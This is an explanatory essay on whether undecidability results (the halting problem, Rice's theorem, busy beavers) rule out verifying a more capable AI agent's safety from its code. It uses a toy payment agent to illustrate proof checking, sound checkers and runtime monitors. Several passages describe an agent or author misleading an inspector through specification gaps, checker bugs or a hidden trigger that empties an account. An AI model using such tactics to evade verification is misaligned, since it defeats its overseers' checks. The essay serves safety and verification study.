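# Undecidability and the limits of verifying a smarter agent's code

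## What would it mean to establish from its code that an agent is safe?

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to establish, from a program's code, what the program will and will not do when it runs. AI agents are programs that choose actions and carry them out on somebody's behalf. An agent can therefore earn trust in a way no person can, because it or its maker can hand over its complete code. The recipient, here called the inspector, may be a person, a company or another program, and has to decide whether to let the agent act. This decision is difficult when the inspector is less capable than the agent and could not have written its code or matched its decisions.

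In the theoretical model in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), each agent receives the other's source code as an input and decides what to do partly by proving things about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists readable code among the possible grounds for trust between agents, but adds that the idea had not yet found practical applications.

An inspector learns little from an agent's disclosed code if the owner runs a different program. Hardware can help detect such a substitution. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area that hardware protects, and remote attestation is a signed statement describing exactly which code and configuration run inside it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), by a team from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, uses attestation to let a developer prove that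 an agent's response came after a particular open-source safety filter had run. The paper warns that a malicious developer could still find ways past the filter. Even when attestation confirms that an inspector has the right code, the inspector still has to determine what that code will do.

### A small payment agent

Take an agent that pays bills out of its owner's account and must never send more than $1,000 in all. Stripped down, its code might look like this:

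```
LIMIT = 1000
spent = 0

while True:
    request = next_request()
    amount = choose(request)
    if amount > 0 and spent + amount <= LIMIT:
        spent = spent + amount
        send(amount)
```

The function `choose` reads a request and returns a whole number of dollars. It contains all of the agent's intelligence. The other lines add up the payments so far and skip any payment that would take the total over the limit.

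*Introduction*, a set of university course notes by Kalhauge, defines a program by its effect on a machine. The program determines the machine's next state from its current one, and a run of the program is the resulting sequence of states. "Algorithm" is a narrower term. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's definition, which requires an algorithm to have exact steps and always come to an end. Long division meets both requirements. The payment agent is not an algorithm in this sense, because it keeps waiting for requests for as long as the computer is on.

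To prove things about all programs, logicians use a very simple model of a computer, the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can (the Church-Turing thesis), so a limit on what Turing machines can compute applies to every programming language. Unlike a real computer, a Turing machine has an endless tape and unlimited time. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that some functions that count as computable would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

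A neural network is also a program. Its weights are numbers, often billions, set by training. A fairly short loop multiplies and adds them to turn an input into an output. The weights and the loop together determine what the machine does next, so full disclosure has to include both. If `choose` is a neural network, the inspector of the payment agent receives a few lines of readable code and an enormous file of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read code.

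### Properties and specifications

A program's textual properties can be read directly from its code, such as how many lines it has, whether it contains a loop, or how often the word `send` occurs. A behavioural property depends only on what the program does. For example, "never sends more than $1,000 in all" is behavioural because any program that acts the same way shares it, however it is written. Safety is difficult to establish from code because it is a behavioural property and the inspector has only the text.

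To establish that a program is safe, someone must first state precisely what it must or must not do. This statement is called a specification. For the payment agent, it could be that the sum of all amounts passed to `send` never exceeds 1,000. A specification differs from what people want the program to achieve. The encyclopedia's article on computer science gives the example of people who want a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The app's specification is more specific: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, and compare each incoming call with it. An app can do all of this and still let an annoying call through. The app is then correct, because correctness is always relative to a specification, but its users can still reasonably complain.

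### Four tasks

Verifying an agent's safety from its code could mean any of four tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. An inspector might want to prove that this one program meets its specification, or to predict exactly what it will do. A more ambitious goal is a method that decides, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Or the inspector might only want to check a proof that someone else supplies.

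For the payment agent, a proof takes a few lines. The claim is that whenever the loop begins a new pass, `spent` equals the sum of all amounts passed to `send` so far and is at most 1,000. This holds at the start of the first pass because both figures are zero. If it holds at the start of any pass, it also holds at the start of the next. When the test in the `if` line fails, neither figure changes. When the test succeeds, both figures change by `amount`, and the test succeeds only if the new value is at most 1,000. The claim therefore holds at the start of every pass. Computer scientists call such a claim a loop invariant.

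The proof requires only that any value `choose` returns is a whole number and that `choose` cannot change `spent` or `LIMIT` or call `send` itself. A network that only multiplies and adds meets those conditions whatever its weights are, so the limit would hold whether the network was brilliant, foolish or hostile. It would also hold if `choose` never returned an answer, because the agent would then send nothing. The proof can ignore the weights because the property is only a spending limit. If the owner had instead required the agent to pay only genuine invoices, whether it did so would depend on the weights, and someone would first have to define "genuine" exactly enough to prove anything about it.

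Even with the proof, the inspector may be unable to predict how much the agent will pay on, say, the third request tomorrow. The amount depends on a request nobody has seen yet and on how the network processes it. Even with the request in hand, the inspector may have no better method than to run the network. If the agent judges bills better than the inspector does, the inspector cannot expect to work out its answers unaided, an observation known as Vinge's principle. The proof still holds because it covers every amount the network could return. Good predictions would not replace it, since an inspector who had predicted a thousand payments correctly would still know nothing for certain about the next one.

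Deciding the question for every possible program is far harder. Logicians call a yes/no question about programs decidable if a single algorithm can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm for nearly every question about behaviour, including whether a program stays within the spending limit. An example partly shows why. Suppose a different payment agent goes through the whole numbers in order, looking for one with some unusual arithmetical property, and sends $5,000 if it finds one. It stays within the limit exactly when no such number exists. An algorithm that answered correctly for all programs would therefore have to settle every mathematical question of that form.

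It can be possible to prove something about a particular program even though no method works for all programs, but people easily infer otherwise. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The few lines about `spent` are likewise a proof about one program. They do not help with the number-hunting agent, but a proof about one program doesn't need to cover others.

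An inspector can still check a proof that someone else has found. In the proof above, the hard part was thinking of the invariant. Once it was written down, anyone could confirm the steps with a little arithmetic. Kalhauge observes that an inspector can require whoever submits a program to prove that it is correct, and then only has to check the proof. Code that arrives with such a proof attached is called proof-carrying code.

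A proof must be formal to be checked mechanically. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) defines a formal proof as one in which every inference is traced back to the axioms, with no step left to intuition. Such proofs are far too long for people to check by hand, so a program called a proof checker does it. The checker can be simple. For example, HOL Light, which Hales describes in detail, derives everything from ten rules of inference, three mathematical axioms and definitions. Because this kind of checker doesn't use any information about how the proof was found, a weak inspector can use it to check the work of a much stronger author.

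The inspector still has to read the statement that the proof proves. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most people can't follow the proof, but the statement is short, and a human has to verify only that the formal version expresses the theorem people meant. He adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. This can happen with the payment agent. If the condition `amount > 0` is deleted from the code, the proof remains valid without any changes, because no step used that condition. If `choose` then returns −5,000, the test succeeds, `spent` drops to −5,000, and the bank ignores the negative payment. The next payment can be $6,000, since −5,000 plus 6,000 is 1,000. The program still meets its specification, because the sum of the amounts passed to `send` has never exceeded 1,000, but the owner has lost $6,000.

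An agent that wanted to mislead an inspector would look for gaps of this kind, and also for flaws in the checker. Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For the riskiest cases, which include unaligned AI, the recipient writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the supplied proof in a sandbox, runs it through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves that statement and no other. According to the manual, the recipient must still trust the logic, the tool, the sandbox, and the statement itself, and must trust that the checkers used don't all share a bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, likewise concludes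 that people should now focus on the specifications.

### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

An inspector without a proof can still use an automatic checker that works from the code alone. Suppose the checker approves a program only if the text contains the two opening lines and the `if` block exactly as printed above, has no other call to `send`, and doesn't change `spent` or `LIMIT` anywhere else. It answers "don't know" for every other program. If the language provides no indirect way to call `send` or change those two variables, this checker is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program (here, one that breaks the limit). It is far from complete, because a complete checker approves every safe program, and this one answers "don't know" for a safe program that sends one dollar and stops.

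Some authors in the technical literature swap the terms "sound" and "complete". Guidance on code analysis tools from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute calls a tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms. Kalhauge attributes the confusion to authors having different questions in mind. A checker that approves only good programs is sound as a judge of programs, but complete as a finder of bugs because it misses none.

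A checker that approves nothing is sound, and one that approves everything is complete, so either property is easy to achieve alone. A checker that had both and always gave a definite answer would have to decide the question for all programs. According to course notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being automatic, always finishing and being exact. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" gives up exactness but can still be automatic and always finish. A Brown University course describes the aim as algorithms that are "wrong in a predictable way". Such a checker can reject the number-hunting agent without settling any mathematical question.

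Practical checkers do better than matching text. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis* explains a common method, which tracks ranges of values instead of exact ones. If a variable is between 0 and 3 and the program adds 1, it is now between 1 and 4. The range always includes every value the variable can actually take, though it may include others, so if the highest payment in the range is under the limit, the real payment is too. But the method can raise false alarms. Suppose a program reads a fee of anywhere from $0 to $5,000, then sends the fee, minus the fee, plus $10. It always sends $10, but the simplest checkers treat the two mentions of the fee as unrelated, so they calculate that the payment could be as high as $5,010 and withhold approval.

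Many everyday tools make the opposite compromise and miss some errors in order to raise fewer alarms. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland list missed errors among the ordinary failings of useful analysers, and Kalhauge's students do not aim for soundness because it is so hard to achieve for real programming languages. A clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that a program is safe if its author may have wanted to get past the tool. An inspector facing a more capable agent needs soundness first. If the checker returns "don't know", the inspector can refuse to run the program or ask for a version that the checker can approve.

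## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove?

Two theorems show that nobody can write a checker that gives a correct answer for every program and never has to say "don't know". Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) supplied the main argument for the question of whether a program ever stops, and Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Both proofs are short enough to follow in full.

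### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it stops after a finite number of steps. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes the text of any program and any input, and correctly determines in finite time whether the program halts on that input. Running the program is not enough, because although this will eventually reveal that a program halts if it does, a program that is still running after a year may still halt later.

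Suppose somebody has written such an algorithm, a function `halts(text, data)` that always returns True or False and is always right. Anyone could then write this program:

```
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass            # run forever
    else:
        return              # stop at once
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program, uses `halts` to find out whether that program would halt on its own text, and then does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source file.

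When `contrary` is given its own text, its call to `halts` returns an answer about that same run. If the answer is True, `contrary` enters the endless loop and never halts, so the answer is wrong. If the answer is False, `contrary` halts at once, so the answer is wrong again. Therefore no version of `halts` can always answer and always be right.

The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it covers every method a computer could carry out, including methods nobody has thought of yet. For each proposed `halts`, it also gives a program on which that version fails. The programmer could add the right answer for that program as a special case, but the patched version is a new function, and it fails on a new `contrary` built from it.

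The version with `halts` is a later restatement. Turing designed his machines to go on printing digits forever, and one of the questions he proved undecidable was whether a given machine ever prints a 0. He used that result to settle Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem), which asked for a general method of determining whether a logical formula is provable. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly if the machine ever prints a 0. A general method for determining provability would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which he had already proved impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, because it shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be undecidable.

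### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem applies to every non-trivial property of programs that depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Let `silent` be a program that runs forever on every input and never gives an output. Suppose `silent` has the property in question. Because the property is non-trivial, there is some program `other` that lacks it. Now suppose somebody has written a function `has_property` that decides the property for every program text. Then the halting problem would have a solution:

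```
def halts(p, i):
    new = text of this program, with p and i filled in:
              def combined(x):
                  run(p, i)          # ignore the result
                  return other(x)
    return not has_property(new)
```

If `p` halts on `i`, `combined` gets past its first line and then gives the same outputs as `other`, so it lacks the property. If `p` runs forever on `i`, `combined` never gets past its first line and gives no output for any `x`, just like `silent`, so it has the property. So the answer from `has_property` is enough to tell whether `p` halts on `i`. `halts` always finishes, because it only writes the text of `combined` and doesn't run it. Since `halts` cannot exist, neither can `has_property`. If `silent` lacks the property, the same argument works if we choose an `other` that has it and remove the word `not`.

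The property "never outputs a number above 1,000" is non-trivial because `silent` has it and a program that always outputs 5,000 lacks it, so no algorithm can decide which programs have it. The proof used only those two facts about the property.

Rice studied the sets of numbers that programs can list, and concluded that no general method can extract any information about such a set from the program that lists it. But he immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Forster later proved Rice's theorem in a doctoral thesis on computability, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof.

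There seems to be a way out. `combined` can get stuck, and an inspector might reasonably insist on agents that always answer. Rice closed this loophole too. He showed that the impossibility remains even if the algorithm has to be right only about programs that give an output for every input. A small example shows why:

```
def prompt(n):
    run p on i for n steps
    if p has halted:
        return 5000
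    return 0
```

`prompt` returns an answer for every `n`, and its running time is easy to estimate in advance. But it returns 5,000 for some `n` exactly when `p` halts on `i`, so an algorithm that could tell whether such programs ever output a number above 1,000 would solve the halting problem. Similarly, a guarantee that `choose`, from the payment agent in the previous section, always returns an amount promptly would not by itself help an inspector find out whether some request will produce a bad amount. Rice pointed out that his result holds even for the primitive recursive functions, a class of programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts.

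### Questions outside the theorem

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, because two programs with different texts can compute the same function. It also does not cover questions about a limited class of programs, if the class is simple enough. For instance, programs with no loops and no other way of repeating a step always halt.

Whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on a given input is decidable, because we can run it for 1,000 steps and see. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because adding a pointless delay to a program can change the answer without changing the program's outputs. Whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on every input is also decidable. A Turing machine can read only about a thousand squares of its tape in 1,000 steps, so there are finitely many cases to try, although far too many in practice. We can also decide whether a machine will ever use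 more than 500 squares on a given input. There are only finitely many possible configurations within 500 squares, so the machine must eventually use more squares, halt, or repeat a configuration. If it repeats one, it loops forever within those squares.

An inspector is more likely to ask whether an agent ever calls a harmful function, such as a `harm()` that could launch a weapon or empty a bank account. Strictly, this isn't a property of the function a program computes either, because two programs can return the same result for every input while only one of them calls `harm()`. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes Rice's theorem as showing that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and gives "harm humans" as an example. Without the condition that the property concerns the function computed, that statement is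 false, because halting within 1,000 steps is non-trivial but decidable.

Their main proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, however. It uses a program that runs another program and then does harm:

```
def halt_harm(p, i):
    run(p, i)
    harm()
```

`p` runs in isolation, so it cannot cause harm itself. `halt_harm` therefore calls `harm()` if and only if `p` halts on `i`, and an algorithm that could tell which programs ever call `harm()` would solve the halting problem. This is very close to Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell whether a machine ever prints a 0, since both properties concern whether an event occurs at some point in a run. Rice's theorem leads directly to the same conclusion if every call to `harm()` counts as part of the program's output, because the property is then behavioural in Rice's sense.

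Neither "halts within 1,000 steps" nor "never calls `harm()`" is a property of the function a program computes. Only the first is decidable, because it has a time limit. "Doesn't call `harm()` in its first million steps on this input" is also decidable, and an inspector can check it by running the program in a simulator for that many steps.

### Finding violations and confirming their absence

An inspector can also run the program in a simulator without a step limit, with `harm()` replaced by a harmless alarm. If the program is going to call `harm()`, the alarm will go off after some finite time. If the call might happen on any of infinitely many inputs, the inspector can run one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on, eventually reaching every step on every input. This algorithm eventually answers "unsafe"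 for every unsafe program, but for a safe program it runs forever without answering.

No algorithm can eventually answer "safe" for every safe program and never for an unsafe one. If one existed, an inspector could run it alongside the algorithm that confirms unsafety. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would always answer, and together they would decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible. Logicians call a property semi-decidable if an algorithm can confirm it whenever it holds but may run forever when it doesn't, so unsafety of this kind is semi-decidable but safety isn't.

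Rice described a general method for confirming semi-decidable properties. An algorithm lists finite sets of outputs, runs all programs in turns, and approves a program once it has produced everything in one of the sets. He conjectured that this method works for every semi-decidable property of a program's outputs, and the Rice-Shapiro theorem confirms it. An algorithm can therefore confirm such a property in every program that has it only if a finite amount of output is always enough to establish it. One consequence, which Rice proved in 1953, is that a program that outputs nothing has no non-trivial semi-decidable property. Such a program obeys every prohibition, so for any prohibition that some program breaks, no algorithm can confirm obedience for every program that obeys.

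The asymmetry can be reversed for requirements that a program do something. "Sends a receipt at some point" is easy to confirm by waiting but impossible, in general, to refute. Other requirements, such as "keeps producing new outputs forever", can be neither confirmed nor refuted in general. No algorithm can confirm this one in every case, because no finite stretch of output establishes it. No algorithm can refute it in every case either, because a program that outputs nothing violates it.

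A long wait without an alarm is also weaker evidence than it seems. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* mentions a Turing machine that tests whether all perfect squares are less than 5. The machine was built with tools that keep machines small but slow, and it ran for more than an hour before it reached the counterexample 9.

In principle, running a program for long enough would show whether it halts. There are only finitely many Turing machines with *n* states, so among those that halt when started on a blank tape, one runs longest. The number of steps it takes is called the busy beaver number, BB(*n*). Anyone who knew BB(*n*), or any larger number, could decide whether an *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. For example, BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine still running after that many steps will never stop. But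 no algorithm can compute such a limit for every *n*, because it would solve the halting problem.

The limits also quickly become too large to be useful. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound on the limit for six states, using three towers of tens in which each ten is the exponent of the one below it. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. The best six-state machine found so far runs for more steps than the value of the third tower, and then halts.

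### A program that runs its own inspector

In the halting proof, `contrary` took its own text as input. A program can also produce its own text, which gives a more direct proof that every inspector fails on some program.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as the recursion theorem. For any mechanical way of turning one program text into another, there is some program that computes the same function before and after the change. A programmer can therefore write any program as though it had its own complete text available.

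An English instruction shows how a program can reproduce its own code without an infinite regress: *Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. A program can use the same method if half of its text is stored as data and the other half is commands that use the data twice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program on an ordinary computer can more easily copy the part of the memory that holds its code.

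Suppose now that `inspector` is any program that examines a text and may return "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". Here "safe" means never calling `harm()`. Somebody can build a copy of `inspector` into the following program:

```
def defiant():
    me = own_text()
    if inspector(me) == "safe":
        harm()
```

If `inspector` returns "safe", `defiant` calls `harm()`, so the inspector has approved an unsafe program. If it returns "unsafe", `defiant` does nothing, so the inspector has wrongly rejected a safe program. If it returns "don't know", `defiant` is again safe, and if it never returns, `defiant` waits forever and never calls `harm()`. In both cases, the inspector has failed to approve a safe program. Melo and colleagues use a program of this kind to explain why no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

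A sound inspector can never approve `defiant`, so `defiant` is safe. Anyone who knows that the inspector is sound can follow this reasoning and be certain that the program is harmless. The inspector cannot approve the program on the strength of the same reasoning, though, because with its approval the program would call `harm()`. (Löb's theorem is behind a similar difficulty for an agent that has to approve its own successor.)

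An inspector could sensibly protect itself by refusing every program in which it recognises its own code, but it would still be refusing a safe program, `defiant`. Keeping the inspector's code secret might stop anyone from writing `defiant`, but the inspector's answer about it would still be wrong, and the theorem covers all program texts, including those nobody will ever write.

`defiant` contains a working copy of its inspector, so it must be at least as large as the inspector and must run for at least as long to reach its decision. Melo and colleagues conclude that inspecting a computer with finite memory would require a much bigger computer, and inspecting that computer would require a bigger one still.

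### Single programs that resist proof

All these results concern methods that have to work for infinitely many programs. For one program on one input, a correct algorithm always exists, because either the algorithm that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. A question about a single program therefore cannot be undecidable, but it can be impossible to prove the answer from a given set of axioms.

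The usual axioms are those of ZFC, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, which is the standard foundation for mathematics. Some program must run forever without there being any proof of this from ZFC. A proof is a finite text that a checker can confirm, so a computer can go through all possible proofs in order. If every program that runs forever had a ZFC proof of that fact, an inspector could search for the proof while running the program. One of the two would finish, and the halting problem would have a solution. (This assumes that ZFC doesn't prove false statements about halting.)

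Aaronson explains how to write such a program:

```
for proof in all_zfc_proofs():
    if proof ends in "0 = 1":
        return                  # a contradiction: halt
```

If ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, this program runs forever. A ZFC proof that it runs forever would amount to a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program runs forever. It also can't prove that the program halts, as long as it never proves that a program halts when that program actually runs forever.

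The program would be long in an ordinary programming language, because it has to contain the rules of logic and the axioms of set theory. Adam Yedidia set out to find how simple a program with this behaviour could be. His thesis, *A relatively small Turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), described a machine with 340,943 states. It tests a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, which is easier to encode than a direct search for a contradiction. Yedidia and Aaronson estimated that a direct search would take millions of states. The following year they published a machine with about 7,900 states. This machine first writes a higher-level program onto its tape and then interprets it, which alone cut the number of states roughly tenfold. Because they used Friedman's statement, they had to assume the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC to conclude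 that the machine runs forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine also relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof.

Stefan O'Rear soon showed that the direct search needed far fewer states than they had thought, with a machine of 1,919 states and then one of 748. Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, explains O'Rear's machine in detail and removes three more states. These machines simplify the search by leaving out one of the axioms, regularity. Ligocki and House explain that this is harmless because any proof of a contradiction in full ZFC can be translated, line by line, into one that doesn't use regularity.

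By August 2025 Andrew Wade had lowered the record to 432 states. It then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, and ChatGPT helped find two of these machines. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting about the 230-state machine, remarked on how small its theory was, apparently a single pattern of axioms that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. The 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, is the current smallest. It uses two symbols, so its entire program is a table of 430 entries.

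Such claims also need to be verified, because they are about what a program does. Ligocki and House noted that the machines down to 432 states could contain minor bugs, because the constructions are so technical and nobody seemed to have verified them formally. The 254-, 230- and 215-state machines come with formal proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A proof checker has therefore confirmed that the 215-state machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, although no proof from ZFC can show that the machine runs forever.

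Whether we can prove that a machine never halts depends on the axioms we use. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a machine with only 192 states that halts if and only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. It doesn't break the record for the smallest machine whose halting ZFC can't settle, because New Foundations is weaker than ZFC, in the sense that ZFC can prove it consistent.

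Mathematicians have determined whether each Turing machine with five states or fewer halts. For five states, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had 181,385,789 machines to settle. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the collaboration's programs, which answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN and each specialise in one pattern of endless behaviour. With enough of these programs, the collaboration settled every machine, and in July 2024 it completed a proof that was checked in Coq. Programs that often answer UNKNOWN can therefore settle a whole class of machines together, if the class is finite and people keep adding new methods.

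Turing thought it possible that people could work out the answers for any given number of machines, but not by a uniform process, and that after enough machines they would need an essentially new method. Whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts depends on an unsolved number puzzle resembling the Collatz problem. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that a 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The smallest machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

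It takes one more line to turn the 215-state machine into a payment agent that breaks the $1,000 limit if the machine ever halts:

```
def agent():
    run(machine_215)        # halts only if ZFC is inconsistent
    send(5000)
```

If ZFC is consistent, this agent never sends anything, and no proof from ZFC shows that it stays within its limit. If ZFC is inconsistent, such a proof exists, because anything follows from a contradiction, but the agent eventually sends the $5,000.

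An inspector that adopts "ZFC is consistent" as a further axiom can prove the agent safe almost at once. But the stronger theory also has cases it can't prove. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle even with a powerful extra axiom about very large infinite sets. Anyone who trusts ZFC enough to rely on its proofs already has good reason to believe that the 215-state agent will never pay out. An inspector that accepts only ZFC proofs will still reject the agent, but the owner loses nothing because an agent that never sends money can't pay bills.

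## Do these theorems show that an AI's safety cannot be verified?

Several papers conclude from the halting problem and Rice's theorem that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI. The theorems are not in dispute, but to apply them to AI, each paper has to assume something about what an advanced AI must be like or what would count as verifying it. Most of the papers' weaknesses are in these assumptions.

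### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known argument is by Alfonseca and colleagues, who first released it in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans.
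2. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and its input (the state of the world) can include any input to a Turing machine. It also has at least one operation that harms humans.
3. Therefore, no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

Statement 1 is a theorem, which we proved in the previous section using the program `halt_harm`. Statement 2 is an assumption. Even if we grant it, the conclusion holds only in the weak sense that no single algorithm makes the right decision about every possible superintelligent program. It doesn't follow that nobody can show a particular superintelligence to be safe.

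The payment agent provides a counterexample. Suppose its owner replaces the neural network in `choose` with an interpreter that runs any program it finds in a request:

```
def choose(request):
    return run_in_sandbox(request.program)
```

The sandbox only lets the program return a whole number. The agent can now simulate any Turing machine, and its `send` operation could do harm, so it fits the assumption. But the proof about `spent` still works because it never depended on how `choose` picks an amount, so no request can make the agent send more than $1,000. The spending limit is provable even though some other questions about this agent are undecidable, such as which requests it will finish processing.

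*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar unsupported inference. It uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour, and concludes that powerful models will be unpredictable. They may well be unpredictable in some respects, but an inspector needs to know only whether any of those respects matter for safety.

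Now suppose there is no sandbox, and a program in a request can call `send` directly. No algorithm can tell, for every request, whether the agent will break its limit. But the inspector doesn't need such an algorithm to see that the agent is unsafe and should be rejected, because somebody could submit a program that sends $5,000.

The definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy has to allow everything harmless, so a sound checker that refuses some harmless programs doesn't count. The strategy must also allow or forbid a whole run in advance, which rules out stepping in partway through. For example, `halt_harm` runs another program and then calls `harm()`. A monitor could let it run and block the call to `harm()` if it came, which would prevent the harm without anyone having to know whether the other program halts.

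The theorem is about predicting harm from a program and its input, so it does not apply to a monitor that blocks a call as it happens. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) nevertheless cites it as showing that nobody can decide at runtime whether an action of a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm. The difficulty for a monitor is recognising a harmful action, which is easy if the action is a call to `harm()` and much harder if it is an email.

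Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution must simulate the program under inspection. Their proof doesn't use this claim, and the loop invariant for the payment agent is a counterexample, because it covers every possible run without simulating any.

Alfonseca and colleagues were more cautious in the journal version than in the first version. They added that people can predict whether some programs halt, and that the best we can hope for in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. A sound checker can do better on the most serious error, approving a harmful program, because it errs only by refusing harmless ones. A low average error rate would also do little to reassure an inspector if the program came from someone trying to fool the checker.

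Both versions dismiss the idea of considering only programs that people can verify. Their reasons are that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program, would take the whole state of the world as its input, and would have to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. But a language that can express any program can also express easily verified ones, and the payment agent's limit holds for every possible input. Whether verifiable programs can be useful against epidemics is an open question that computability theory doesn't answer.

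The authors also compared a superintelligence to the busy beavers. They noted that about 40 five-state Turing machines were still unresolved, and thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than such tiny machines. Mathematicians have since resolved those cases. More importantly, a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Nobody knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, while the proof of the spending limit takes a few lines even if `choose` contains billions of numbers.

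Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects specifically to the use of Rice's theorem. He built a formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

### Programs we choose and programs we receive

CSER's reply to the journal article accepts the theorem about arbitrary programs, but argues that people who build AI care about particular ones. Engineers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and can write its code to be easier to verify. The reply even questions whether a system running arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent, since an intelligent system would choose routines likely to finish and to help. Similarly, a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, but we don't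 conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

This is a good answer for a designer, who can write another version of a program if they can't prove that the first is safe. They have no reason to include a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture in a program that pays bills. Similarly, according to the reply, it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

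An inspector is in a weaker position because somebody else wrote the code and may have deliberately made it hard to verify. This needn't take much effort. An author who knows the solution to a hard mathematical puzzle could write an agent that searches for the solution and empties the owner's account when it finds it. The author knows that the search will succeed and roughly when, but the inspector can read every line and still not know whether it will ever end. Ordinary engineers rarely write such programs, but that doesn't protect the inspector from an author who sets out to write one.

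The developer of a neural network is partly in the inspector's position, because training sets the weights and no person designs them in detail. CSER's reply applies fully to the code that engineers write around the network, but less well to the network itself.

Inspectors can't choose what others write, but they can refuse every program that arrives without a safety proof they can check. They would then refuse the puzzle-solving agent along with every other program that lacks a proof. Inspectors will sometimes refuse a safe program, but an honest author can rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe.

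### Models that are safe by construction

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, the journal version of a 2024 preprint) assumes that somebody has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and a model's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Melo and colleagues think developers should respond by building models whose alignment follows from their design.

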